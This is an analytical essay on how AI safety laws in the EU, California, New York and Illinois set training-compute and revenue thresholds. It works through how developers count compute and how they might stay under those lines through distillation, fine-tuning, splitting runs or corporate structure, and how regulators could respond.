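An AI developer calculates its own training compute, much as French employers count their own staff on the tax return. When the total is close to a threshold, a difference of a few percent can determine whether a safety law covers the model. A developer that wants to stay below the line can train a smaller model or look for operations it doesn't have to count.

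### The compute lines in law

The EU AI Act regulates *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The 10²³ figure is the Commission's rule of thumb, but the Act itself sets a higher line at 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that a model above that line is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses a "systemic risk".

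The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the extra duties above the higher line. The provider must test the model, partly by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure from theft. Reaching 10²⁵ adds more duties for developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence than for others, because they also lose an exemption from some of the ordinary documentation duties.

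These duties began in August 2025, though providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records a 2026 amendment that postponed the law's separate rules for high-risk AI systems. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

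A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Providers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is below the line, they still have to track the compute they use, because later training can take the model over it.

In its notice, the provider can argue that the model doesn't belong in the category, for example because benchmark results show that it lags behind the best models. The provider carries the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. Pointing to safeguards doesn't help, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still has risks that someone must manage. The Commission can also designate a model below the line if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. A model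 trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP can therefore still be designated, but the Commission has to make the case instead of the developer.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its line ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law covers developers that have trained such a model or started to, and that the total includes both initial training and later modifications. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, certain developers must publish a framework for managing risks, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, and send information about catastrophic risks to the state's emergency office. The National Law Review adds that they have either 15 days or 24 hours to report a critical safety incident. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million face the most requirements. New York's and Illinois's frontier model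 laws also use 10²⁶.

According to Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute line in practice. That line was also 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute.

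### A model just over the European line

For a standard large language model, developers can estimate training compute from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The *parameters* are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and a *token* is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

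Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 4 percent below the European line. But the developer also spends 0.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP generating *synthetic data*, which is training text written by an AI model. It spends another 0.5 × 10²⁴ on *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the training process favours whatever scored well. The full total is 1.04 × 10²⁵, so whether the EU rules apply depends on what the developer has to count:

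| What the total includes | FLOP | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 4% below the line |
| Initial training and synthetic data | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 1% below |
| Initial training and reinforcement learning | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | 1% above |
| All three | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 4% above |

The developer could also get under the line by cutting about 330 billion tokens (4 percent of the text) or about 8 billion of the model's 200 billion parameters.

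This model is far below California's line. At the same ratio of text to parameters, the developer would need about 645 billion parameters and 26 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ in initial training alone. Each number is only about 3.2 times larger than in the example, because compute depends on their product.

The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. A *mixture-of-experts* model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can have many more parameters for the same compute. A developer that chooses this design has a lower total because it performs fewer operations, not because it counts them differently.

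### What developers have to count

The European Commission's guidelines for the 10²⁵ line start from the principle that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research service, similarly recommended counting all compute that directly updates the released model's parameters, with exclusions only under clear criteria. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

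Under these guidelines, the example model is over the line. Reinforcement learning counts because it changes the parameters. Generating synthetic data also counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. The Commission makes that exception because it may be impossible to tell public synthetic text from other public text. The exception also gives a developer near the line a reason to publish its synthetic data, although in this example the total would still be over the line, at 1.01 × 10²⁵.

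In reinforcement learning, developers often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to score the first model's attempts. The Commission lets them leave out the compute used to train it. If more than 0.4 × 10²⁴ of the example's 0.5 × 10²⁴ had gone into training a reward model, the total would fall below the line. Developers can also leave out the compute they use to test a finished model, which is sensible because otherwise a developer near the line could stay under it by testing less. In *distillation*, where a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a larger one, the compute that trained the larger model doesn't count either.

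**Discarded runs** are harder to classify. The Commission excludes work that helps only by teaching the researchers something, such as experiments that lead to a more efficient training method. So a developer that uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a failed run and then starts again from scratch can probably leave out the failed run. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, goes further and recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches of a model.

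Suppose a developer spends 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a first stage of training, then trains four branches from that point at 10²⁴ FLOP each and releases the best one. The released model took 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the whole project took 1.25 × 10²⁵. Picking the best of four branches will usually give a better model than training only one, so the discarded branches contributed to its capabilities. The Commission accepts this reasoning for synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. The guidelines don't explicitly extend this rule to branches, and a developer near the line would be tempted to call the three discarded branches exploratory research.

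If every failed run counted, however, an inexperienced team that wasted half of its compute could face extra duties for a model no more capable than a competitor's exempt one. A reasonable compromise might be to count branches that the developer compared when choosing what to release, and exclude runs that broke. But somebody would have to check the developer's account of why it abandoned each run.

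For **merged and continued models**, the Commission counts the compute used to train the original models. Developers can merge two trained models by averaging their parameters, so two models of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count as one of 1.2 × 10²⁵. The same rule applies when a developer uses an existing model as the starting point for a new one.

A provider can't reset the total by releasing a new version, because the Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of the main training run, including work after release, as part of the same model. A model released at 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cross the line once the provider had used more than another 0.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on updates.

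**Low-precision arithmetic** doesn't lower the total, because the Commission counts all floating-point operations equally, whatever their precision. Computers can store a model's numbers with more or fewer digits, and many AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. Training at the lower precision can therefore save a lot of time and money. If a law counted each 8-bit operation as half an operation, the example model would fall to 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and be exempt.

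The EU threshold may still leave a gap for training done in integers, because it mentions only floating-point operations, whereas the 2023 US order counted "integer or floating-point operations". A developer that did much of its training in integers could argue that those operations don't count. That would be risky, because the Commission could still designate the model based on its capabilities.

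Both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude *recomputation*. To save memory, developers often throw away intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. If the developer in the example repeated all the initial processing this way, it would perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, and the total would rise from 1.04 × 10²⁵ to 1.36 × 10²⁵. The model would be no more capable, so this exclusion is much easier to defend than the one for discarded branches.

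### How accurate the estimate has to be

The Commission also lets developers estimate compute from their hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation

*Utilisation* is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. In one of the Commission's examples, the chips have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and run at 50 percent of it. At that rate, 10,000 of them would perform 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations in about 24 days. If the developer put the utilisation at 48 percent instead, the estimate would be 9.98 × 10²⁴, just under the line.

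The guidelines allow an overall error of 30 percent of the reported estimate. A developer that reported 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be within the margin even if the true figure were 1.04 × 10²⁵. The developer must still document its method and assumptions and report its best estimate, so it can't simply subtract 30 percent. But when several assumptions are defensible, a developer has a reason to choose the ones that give a lower figure, and the Commission would find it hard to prove bad faith.

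Bunching of reported training runs just below 10²⁵ might mainly reflect how developers reported their compute, as the French spike at 49 employees seems to reflect how firms reported their staff. It wouldn't show that developers had trained smaller models. To tell the difference, a regulator would need a second record. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the hardware estimate with the estimate from parameters and tokens, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. They also point out that companies that rent out computing power could check how much a customer used without seeing the model. This check wouldn't cover developers that own their data centres.

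### Splitting a run across sites or firms

Developers can divide a training run between several data centres. Whether this helps them avoid a rule depends on whether the rule counts compute by model or by facility.

The EU and California lines count operations per model, so spreading a run over several sites doesn't lower the total. If a developer splits the example run evenly over four sites, each performs 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, but the model still took 1.04 × 10²⁵. Ammonia systems, by contrast, can become exempt if they are moved further apart.

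A rule for data centres is easier to avoid. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter essay written soon after the veto of SB 1047, discusses "know your customer" rules, which require a data centre's owner to verify who is using it for very large training runs. SB 1047 included such a rule for any customer using enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and the US Commerce Department had proposed its own. A customer that needs slightly more than 10²⁶ operations could buy a quarter of them at each of four facilities, and none of them would have to check its identity.

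Under rules that count compute by model, splitting a training run across data centres doesn't lower the total that the developer must report. The essay therefore overstates the problem for these rules when it presents decentralised training as a challenge to compute thresholds in general. Splitting the run does make a false report harder to catch, because each data centre has records of only part of it. A regulator could address this by combining the records of several data centres, if it knew which customers were working together.

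Splitting a run is also technically difficult because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model's parameters. Hyperdimensional notes that even the speed of light in fibre-optic cable becomes a constraint. The amount of data matters too. For a model with 200 billion parameters, one full set of updates at two bytes each is 400 gigabytes, which would take eight seconds to send over a 400-gigabit-per-second connection. A developer can compress the updates or send them less often, but it has to make sure the model still trains properly.

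Developers have good reasons to solve these problems even if they aren't trying to avoid a threshold. It may be easier to find two gigawatts of electricity in each of five places than ten gigawatts in one, and universities could pool clusters that are too small for large runs on their own. So a regulator shouldn't treat a split run as a sign of avoidance.

Dividing the work between independent firms is a better way to stay under the European line. If one company pays another to do part of the training, the Commission treats the result as the first company's model and counts all the compute. But suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and releases it, and company B independently trains it further with 2 × 10²⁴. The resulting model took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the Commission normally treats B as the provider of a new model only if B used more than a third of the original compute, here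 3 × 10²⁴. Company A is below the line and company B usually has no provider duties, so a model above 10²⁵ can exist without anyone having to notify the Commission.

Two firms that planned this together would be taking a risk, because the exception depends on B not acting on A's behalf. The one-third test is also only indicative, and the Commission judges each case separately. California's wording seems stricter. It adds the compute used for initial training to the compute used for later modifications, so a company that took someone else's model past 10²⁶ operations would apparently have trained a frontier model.

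### What a developer gains by staying under

A smaller training run usually means a less capable model, so a developer must weigh that loss against the cost of the duties. Compute prices give a rough idea of which developers would shrink their runs to stay under a line. SB 1047's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million imply a price of about $1 per 10¹⁸ operations. At that price, a training run at the European line of 10²⁵ operations costs about $10 million in compute.

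Assume that each 1 percent of extra compute is worth the same amount to a developer, and that without the rule it would keep adding compute until the last 1 percent only just paid for itself. If it would have chosen a run r times as large as the line, stopping at the line costs it:

$10 million × (r ln r − (r − 1))

The first term is the value of the lost capability, and the second is the saving on compute.

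| Compute it would have chosen | Value of lost capability | Saving on compute | Net cost of stopping at 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 × 10²⁵ | $408,000 | $400,000 | $8,000 |
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ | $6.1 million | $5 million | $1.1 million |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | $13.9 million | $10 million | $3.9 million |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | $33 million | $20 million | $13 million |
| 10²⁶ | $230 million | $90 million | $140 million |

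The developer in the example gives up only $8,000 by cutting its run by 4 percent, so almost any duty would make the cut worthwhile. If the duties cost $1 million over the life of a model, developers planning runs of up to about 1.48 × 10²⁵ would shrink them to stay below the line. If the duties cost $4 million, that limit would rise to just over 2 × 10²⁵. As with the chemical plant, quadrupling the cost of the duties roughly doubles the distance above the line over which developers would cut their runs.

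At California's line of 10²⁶, every dollar figure in the table would be ten times larger. A duty that costs $1 million to meet would then give developers a reason to stay below the line only if their planned runs were within about 14 percent of it, compared with 48 percent at Europe's line of 10²⁵. If compliance costs the same, we should therefore expect less bunching at California's line, relative to the size of the runs.

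The dollar amounts are only illustrative, since compute gets cheaper and a real developer's profits don't rise so smoothly. A leading developer probably loses more by staying under the line than the table shows. Its customers may switch to a competitor whose model is slightly better, and a developer that would otherwise train at 10²⁶ would have to give up nine-tenths of its compute to stay under the European line. It also saves less, because a company that already tests its models for dangerous capabilities and has strong security would do much of the required work without the law. Once one of its models is above the line, the company can reuse some of its risk-management work for others, so keeping a second model below the line saves less than keeping the first one there.

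A **follower**, a developer whose models are some way behind the best, is much more likely to plan a run near 10²⁵. It may have no safety team, and it would have to spread the cost of compliance over fewer customers. If it releases its models as open source, crossing the line would also end its exemption from documentation duties. A small cut in compute to stay below the line therefore makes most sense for followers.

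But unlike a cold store with 10,400 pounds of ammonia, a follower in Europe can cross the line, notify the Commission and argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission says that this standard rises as the best models improve, and that it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. A model at 1.04 × 10²⁵ that does clearly worse than the leaders on benchmarks would have a decent case. But the developer would have to meet the duties until the Commission accepted the argument, so cutting 4 percent of the training text may still be cheaper and more certain.

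As training methods improve, followers also lose less capability by staying under a fixed line. Hyperdimensional gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which had, according to the essay, 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks. A developer that kept every run at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore still release a better model each year, though its rivals above the line would be improving too. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute lines to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means regulators have to keep moving the lines. The Commission can change the European figure without a new Act. In California, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a state agency must recommend every year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the state's definitions. If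 developers expect a line to rise soon, they have less reason to redesign a model to fit under it, because they could train the larger version a year later without the duties.

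## Distillation, fine-tuning and inference under a compute line

A compute line works best if models trained with the same number of operations are about equally capable. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that weaken the link between training compute and capability. A developer can train a finished model further, enlarge it, use it to train another model, or run it with more compute per answer. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote while the US order of October 2023 was still in force, and later laws have closed some of the gaps they found.

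### Fine-tuning a finished model

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, usually on a small, specially selected dataset. It typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute and mostly adjusts abilities the model already has.

A developer could disguise part of a large training run as fine-tuning. Suppose it has a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It could train that model on general text for another 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of starting a new run above the 10²⁶ threshold. The 2023 executive order didn't make clear whether compute from the two runs should be added together. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already over the threshold.

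Pistillo and Villalobos didn't want to count every small adjustment, because people had already published more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, a family of open models. They looked for the smallest amount of extra training that makes a detectable difference. In the data they used, a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute to the power of 0.15. The error varies by about 1 percent by chance, so they required a fall of 2 percent:

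extra compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1 ≈ 14.4 percent

They rounded this up to 15 percent and proposed counting fine-tuning only if all rounds together exceeded that level. This would create a second threshold to stay under. A developer could train a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fine-tune it with 14 percent more, and have an exempt model that took 1.13 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Average prediction error can also hide large gains on particular tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that greatly improved some results with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute.

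New York and California chose a simpler rule. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts the original training run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the wording comes almost verbatim from California's SB 53. The developer in the example would therefore be over the compute line in both states.

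In Europe, a provider has to count its own fine-tuning, but another company that fine-tunes the model usually has no provider duties if it uses less than a third of the original compute. By the formula above, a third more compute reduces prediction error by about 4 percent, twice the improvement that Pistillo and Villalobos considered detectable.

If the second company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the European Commission uses a fixed limit. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk category and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it isn't. For an original model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and outside that category, the second company can use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it knows or can estimate the original figure, but only about 3.3 × 10²² if it can't. Developers of open models could spare their users some legal trouble by publishing their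 training compute.

A company that crosses the one-third limit has to document only its own changes. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk category, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the company must notify the Commission. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently cross the limit.

### Enlarging a trained model

In *model expansion*, a developer adds new, untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. The enlarged model learns faster than one of the same size trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which expansion saved between 20 and 76 percent of the compute.

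A developer that enlarges an existing model might count only the compute it used afterward, so that neither stage of training crosses the line by itself. The EU rules prevent this by adding the stages together, and the state laws probably do too, since an enlarged model seems to be a "material modification" of the old one.

The other gap remains even when a law counts the compute from both stages. If expansion halves the compute needed, a developer can train a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP that would otherwise have taken 1.6 × 10²⁵, and stay under the European threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos propose lower thresholds for expanded models of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in Europe and 5 × 10²⁵ in the United States, or 2 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ to allow for the largest savings.

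The argument for a separate, lower line is that equally capable models should face the same rules. But a better training algorithm also saves compute, and nobody proposes a separate line for each algorithm. The cited savings also come largely from small models such as BERT and GPT-2, so a discount based on them could be badly wrong for a run near 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Distillation, step by step

In distillation, a smaller model (the *student*) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the *teacher*). Suppose a company has a teacher with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, and wants a student with 40 billion parameters that is cheaper to run.

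The company first trains the student on 12 trillion tokens of ordinary text. The teacher then generates 1 trillion tokens in response to a large set of prompts, using about two operations per parameter for each token. Finally, the company trains the student on the teacher's text, which should contain more worked solutions and fewer mistakes than average web text.

| Step | FLOP | Does it count towards the student's total in the EU? |
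|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Training the student on ordinary text | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Teacher writes 1 trillion tokens | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes, unless the text is publicly accessible |
| Training the student on the teacher's text | 0.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| **Student's total** | **5.1 × 10²⁴** | |

The student's total is about half the European line, although the teacher is 12 times over it. If the company kept only the best fifth of what the teacher wrote, the teacher would have to write 5 trillion tokens. Generating them would take 10²⁵ operations alone and bring the student's total to 1.3 × 10²⁵, above the line.

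How much distillation matters for a compute threshold depends on how closely the student model's performance matches its teacher's. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that a student can be comparable to its teacher with up to ten times less compute. Orca, for example, learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's training compute. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT. But these figures compare only size and compute, and a student a tenth of its teacher's size can still perform noticeably worse.

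Pistillo and Villalobos also report a better guide, a comparison of distilled models with models trained without a teacher. The best distilled models reached the same performance with 60 percent less compute. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of the experiments weren't designed to measure savings. The gap between student and teacher probably also varies by task. A small model may learn a method for solving equations quite well but have too few parameters to store all the chemistry facts stored in the teacher. The most useful evidence for safety rules would be scores for the student and the teacher on the same tests of dangerous abilities.

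Two related techniques come from reinforcement learning. In *kickstarting*, a student model learns a task from trained models but can outperform them. One student needed about a tenth of the training steps to match a model trained from scratch. *Reincarnation* uses earlier models to speed up the training of a new one. It cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the new model only had to match the old one, but by a factor of 2 to 5 when it had to do better. If the same holds for language models, reusing earlier models helps followers catch up more than it helps leaders move ahead.

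Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that a law could either cover every student whose teacher is above the compute threshold or divide the threshold by ten for models that reuse others, giving 10²⁴ FLOP in Europe and 10²⁵ in the United States. Dividing by 2.5 instead, to match a compute saving of that size, would lower the European threshold only to 4 × 10²⁴. The example student would be above either of these lower European thresholds. Covering every student of a large teacher would include it in the United States too, but would also impose frontier-model duties on a tiny model built for phones.

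### New York's short-lived rule on distilled models

New York adopted a narrower version of the first fix. Under the 2025 text of the RAISE Act, a frontier model was one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute, or one distilled from such a model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the definition of distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

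The $5 million minimum protected small projects but created another threshold. At the earlier price of $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, training the example student costs about $3.1 million, or $5.1 million including the cost of generating the teacher's text. So whether the law covered the student might have depended on which model's budget included that text. A developer could also have argued that its student wasn't similar enough to the teacher, or that it had used reinforcement learning, which the definition didn't mention.

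Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original law in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended version drops the rule on distilled models and takes effect in January 2027. Cooley explains that most of the amendments brought New York into line with California, so dropping the rule is weak evidence that lawmakers thought it was bad.

The amended law still treats copying a model's parameters differently from copying its outputs. If a company makes a student model by removing parts of a teacher model and retraining the rest, the student is arguably a modification of the teacher, so the compute used to train the teacher counts toward the student's total. The EU rules also count it. Neither set of rules counts the teacher's training compute if the student is trained from scratch using only the teacher's text. A developer that wants to stay under a compute threshold therefore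 has a reason to train on the teacher's text rather than reuse its parameters, even if that takes more work.

### Who owns the teacher and whether it is for sale

Pistillo and Villalobos also consider an "incognito" teacher, which a company trains above the line and never releases. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, raises the same possibility in Europe, because the AI Act regulates models that companies put on the EU market. He adds that the Act's capability test might still cover the student.

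The European Commission's guidelines may also cover the teacher model. They count a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to providing a product or service to others. A student model sold in Europe could hardly have been made without the text its teacher generated, so the Commission could argue that the teacher was essential. The guidelines don't address whether producing training data qualifies.

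Keeping a teacher model unreleased helps a company less under the New York law. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started to, is a frontier developer, whether or not they release it. A frontier developer above the revenue line must publish a framework that covers risks from using its models internally, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report for the student model, since the student isn't a frontier model.

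If the teacher model belongs to another company, the student's developer may not know how large it is. Generating a trillion tokens takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations if the teacher uses a trillion parameters for each token, but only 2 × 10²³ if it uses 100 billion. The developer has to estimate the teacher's compute, and because only the teacher's owner can check the estimate, the developer has some room to choose a low figure.

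US politicians have mostly treated distillation by outsiders as theft. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) describes the BLADE Act, which would require the government to publish a list of foreign entities that illegally distil American models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that policymakers should regulate harmful conduct rather than the technique. Neither approach would affect a company that distils its own teacher model to stay below a compute line.

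The danger is smaller if the teacher model already complies with the law, because its owner has tested it and knows roughly what a weaker copy could do. The European Commission lists distillation among the ways a provider develops a model, and its rule is that a provider's later work doesn't create a new model. The teacher's duties could therefore extend to the student. However, a student with a large initial training run of its own looks more like a new model, and the guidelines don't settle the question. The question matters most if the company sells access to the teacher behind safeguards but lets anyone download the student and remove its safeguards.

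### More compute for each answer

*Inference* is the use of a trained model to answer requests. Developers can improve the answers by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it make many attempts and choosing the best. In one maths test that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, making ten times as many attempts helped as much as using five times the training compute.

By one estimate, using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can have the same effect as using about 100 times the training compute. Beyond that, the gains level off for most tasks. They continue in maths and coding, where 100,000 to a million times the inference compute can have the same effect as 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute. This may be because a computer can often check which attempt is right.

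A model trained efficiently with 10²⁴ FLOP normally uses about 10¹¹ operations to produce a token. By one estimate, raising that to 10¹⁴ operations per token would make it perform like a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. The compute counted toward the threshold would stay at 10²⁴ FLOP, because none of the compute thresholds include the operations used to answer customers.

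Developers can also combine models without retraining them. Harned describes an experiment in which six openly available models passed answers to one another and together beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated benchmark that closely tracks human preferences. The result shows why one model's training compute can understate what a system of several models can do, although a system isn't more dangerous just because people prefer its answers.

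Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, thinks this could undermine compute lines more generally. If more of a model's ability comes from reasoning, more companies can build advanced models without a huge training run, and regulators can't rely on watching a few known leaders. He wrote in January 2025, when press reports claimed that larger initial training runs were bringing disappointing gains, while reasoning models were improving quickly. He noted that others disputed those reports, but his legal argument doesn't depend on them.

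Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The compute it uses counts towards the lines, but if it improves abilities more per operation than initial training does, a model can be much more capable than its total training compute suggests. Researchers can't calculate that advantage from a benchmark score alone. They would have to compare models with the same initial training but different amounts of reinforcement learning and inference, and for many models even the total training compute isn't public. The ratios from Pistillo and Villalobos rest on experiments from before most reasoning models existed, so they are a rough guide at best.

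Pistillo and Villalobos propose to fix this by converting extra inference into its equivalent in training compute and adding it to the total. This would be hard to apply because customers often decide how long a model reasons, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it as many times as they like. Developers could also no longer know before training whether the law would cover their models. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that regulators might have to monitor hundreds of smaller models.

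Replacing training compute with extra inference is expensive for popular products. At $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, training with 10²⁴ operations instead of 10²⁶ saves $99 million. A 500-token answer then costs about 5 cents with the smaller model and its extra inference, compared with 0.05 cents with the larger one. After about 2 billion answers, the extra inference has cost as much as the smaller training run saved. A company with a few large customers might never produce that many answers, and someone who wanted a handful of very good answers for a harmful purpose would not.

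### Cheap models and avoidance

Developers have a good reason to distil models even where no law applies. The example student uses 25 times fewer operations per token than its teacher. At the same price for compute, that saves about a tenth of a cent on each 500-token answer, so the $5.1 million spent on the student pays for itself after about 5.3 billion answers. A small, capable model is therefore very weak evidence that its developer was trying to avoid regulation.

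The lack of a cluster just below the line is also only weak evidence that developers aren't avoiding it. The example student model sits at half the European line, well below the bins where a bunching study would look for excess mass, so a company could distill models purely to escape the rules without producing visible bunching.

Stopping a student model's training early would be stronger evidence of bunching. Running costs depend on how many parameters a student has, not on how long it trained. A developer that cares only about those costs would keep training a small model for as long as the improvement was worth the money, even past 10²⁵ FLOP. Running costs would not easily explain why a developer repeatedly stopped at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP while more training was still clearly improving the model.

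Researchers could also compare developers that sell in Europe with those that don't. If the first group began keeping its large teacher models in-house after the duties started in August 2025, while similar developers outside the European market kept releasing theirs, running costs alone wouldn't explain the difference. Companies also withhold models for other reasons, such as safety and fear of copying, so planning documents from before the training run would be better evidence. If engineers chose the student model's size to fit a particular chip, the documents should show that. A spreadsheet that worked backwards from 10²⁵ would suggest that they were trying to stay under the threshold.

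## Company structure and revenue tests in AI laws

In California, New York and Illinois, a developer that has trained a model above the state's compute threshold can still avoid most of the state's duties if its annual revenue is below the $500 million threshold. Revenue belongs to whichever company makes the sale, so a group could keep its model developer's revenue low by selling through another company. To prevent this, the laws add up the revenue of related companies. How well that works depends on which companies count as related.

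### The $500 million test

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same revenue test. So does New York's amended law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's original test was based on spending and, according to Cooley, covered developers whose compute costs exceeded $5 million for a single frontier model and $100 million in total.

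California and Illinois use identical wording to define an "affiliate" as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller, whether directly or through other companies. All of an affiliate's revenue counts, not just revenue from AI. A retailer with $50 billion in sales would therefore be a large frontier developer as soon as it started training its first frontier model.

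In California, a frontier developer's duties depend on the revenue line as follows:

| | $500 million or less | More than $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Published framework for managing catastrophic risks | Not required | Required, with a yearly review |
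| Summaries of risks from internal use | Not required | Sent to the state, normally every three months |
| Serious safety incidents | Must report | Must report |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation | No retaliation, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalties | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The provision in the last row weakens the duties that still apply below the revenue threshold. A developer with $90 million in revenue that failed to report a serious incident would violate SB 53, but the act sets fines only for large developers. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill also limited its main fines to large developers.

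Crossing the threshold costs more in Illinois. From 2027 a large developer there must pay a fee and file a statement that names its main owners, and from 2028 it must also hire an independent auditor every year.

### One group, two companies

Suppose a group has $620 million in annual revenue from outside customers. Its model company trains a frontier model and brings in $90 million, and its product company brings in the other $530 million by selling a chatbot built on that model. If the same parent controls both companies, their revenues are counted together and the model company is a large frontier developer.

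Suppose instead that the product company holds only 45 percent of the model company and doesn't control it, while the founders hold the rest. The model company's revenue under the test is then $90 million, and most of its duties no longer apply. The product company's $530 million in revenue doesn't trigger those duties, because it hasn't trained a frontier model. In New York, companies that only license, host or build on other developers' models aren't frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. The same model could reach the same customers without either company having to publish a risk framework.

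However, the product company would have to avoid changing the model's parameters. All three states count fine-tuning together with the original training, so if the product company fine-tuned the model itself, a regulator could argue that it had become a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million.

The California and Illinois laws also don't explain how to treat sales within a group. If the product company earned $430 million from customers and paid the model company $90 million of that for access, the two companies' revenues would add up to $520 million, which is above the threshold. Consolidated accounts would leave out the internal payment, so the group's revenue would be $430 million, which is below it.

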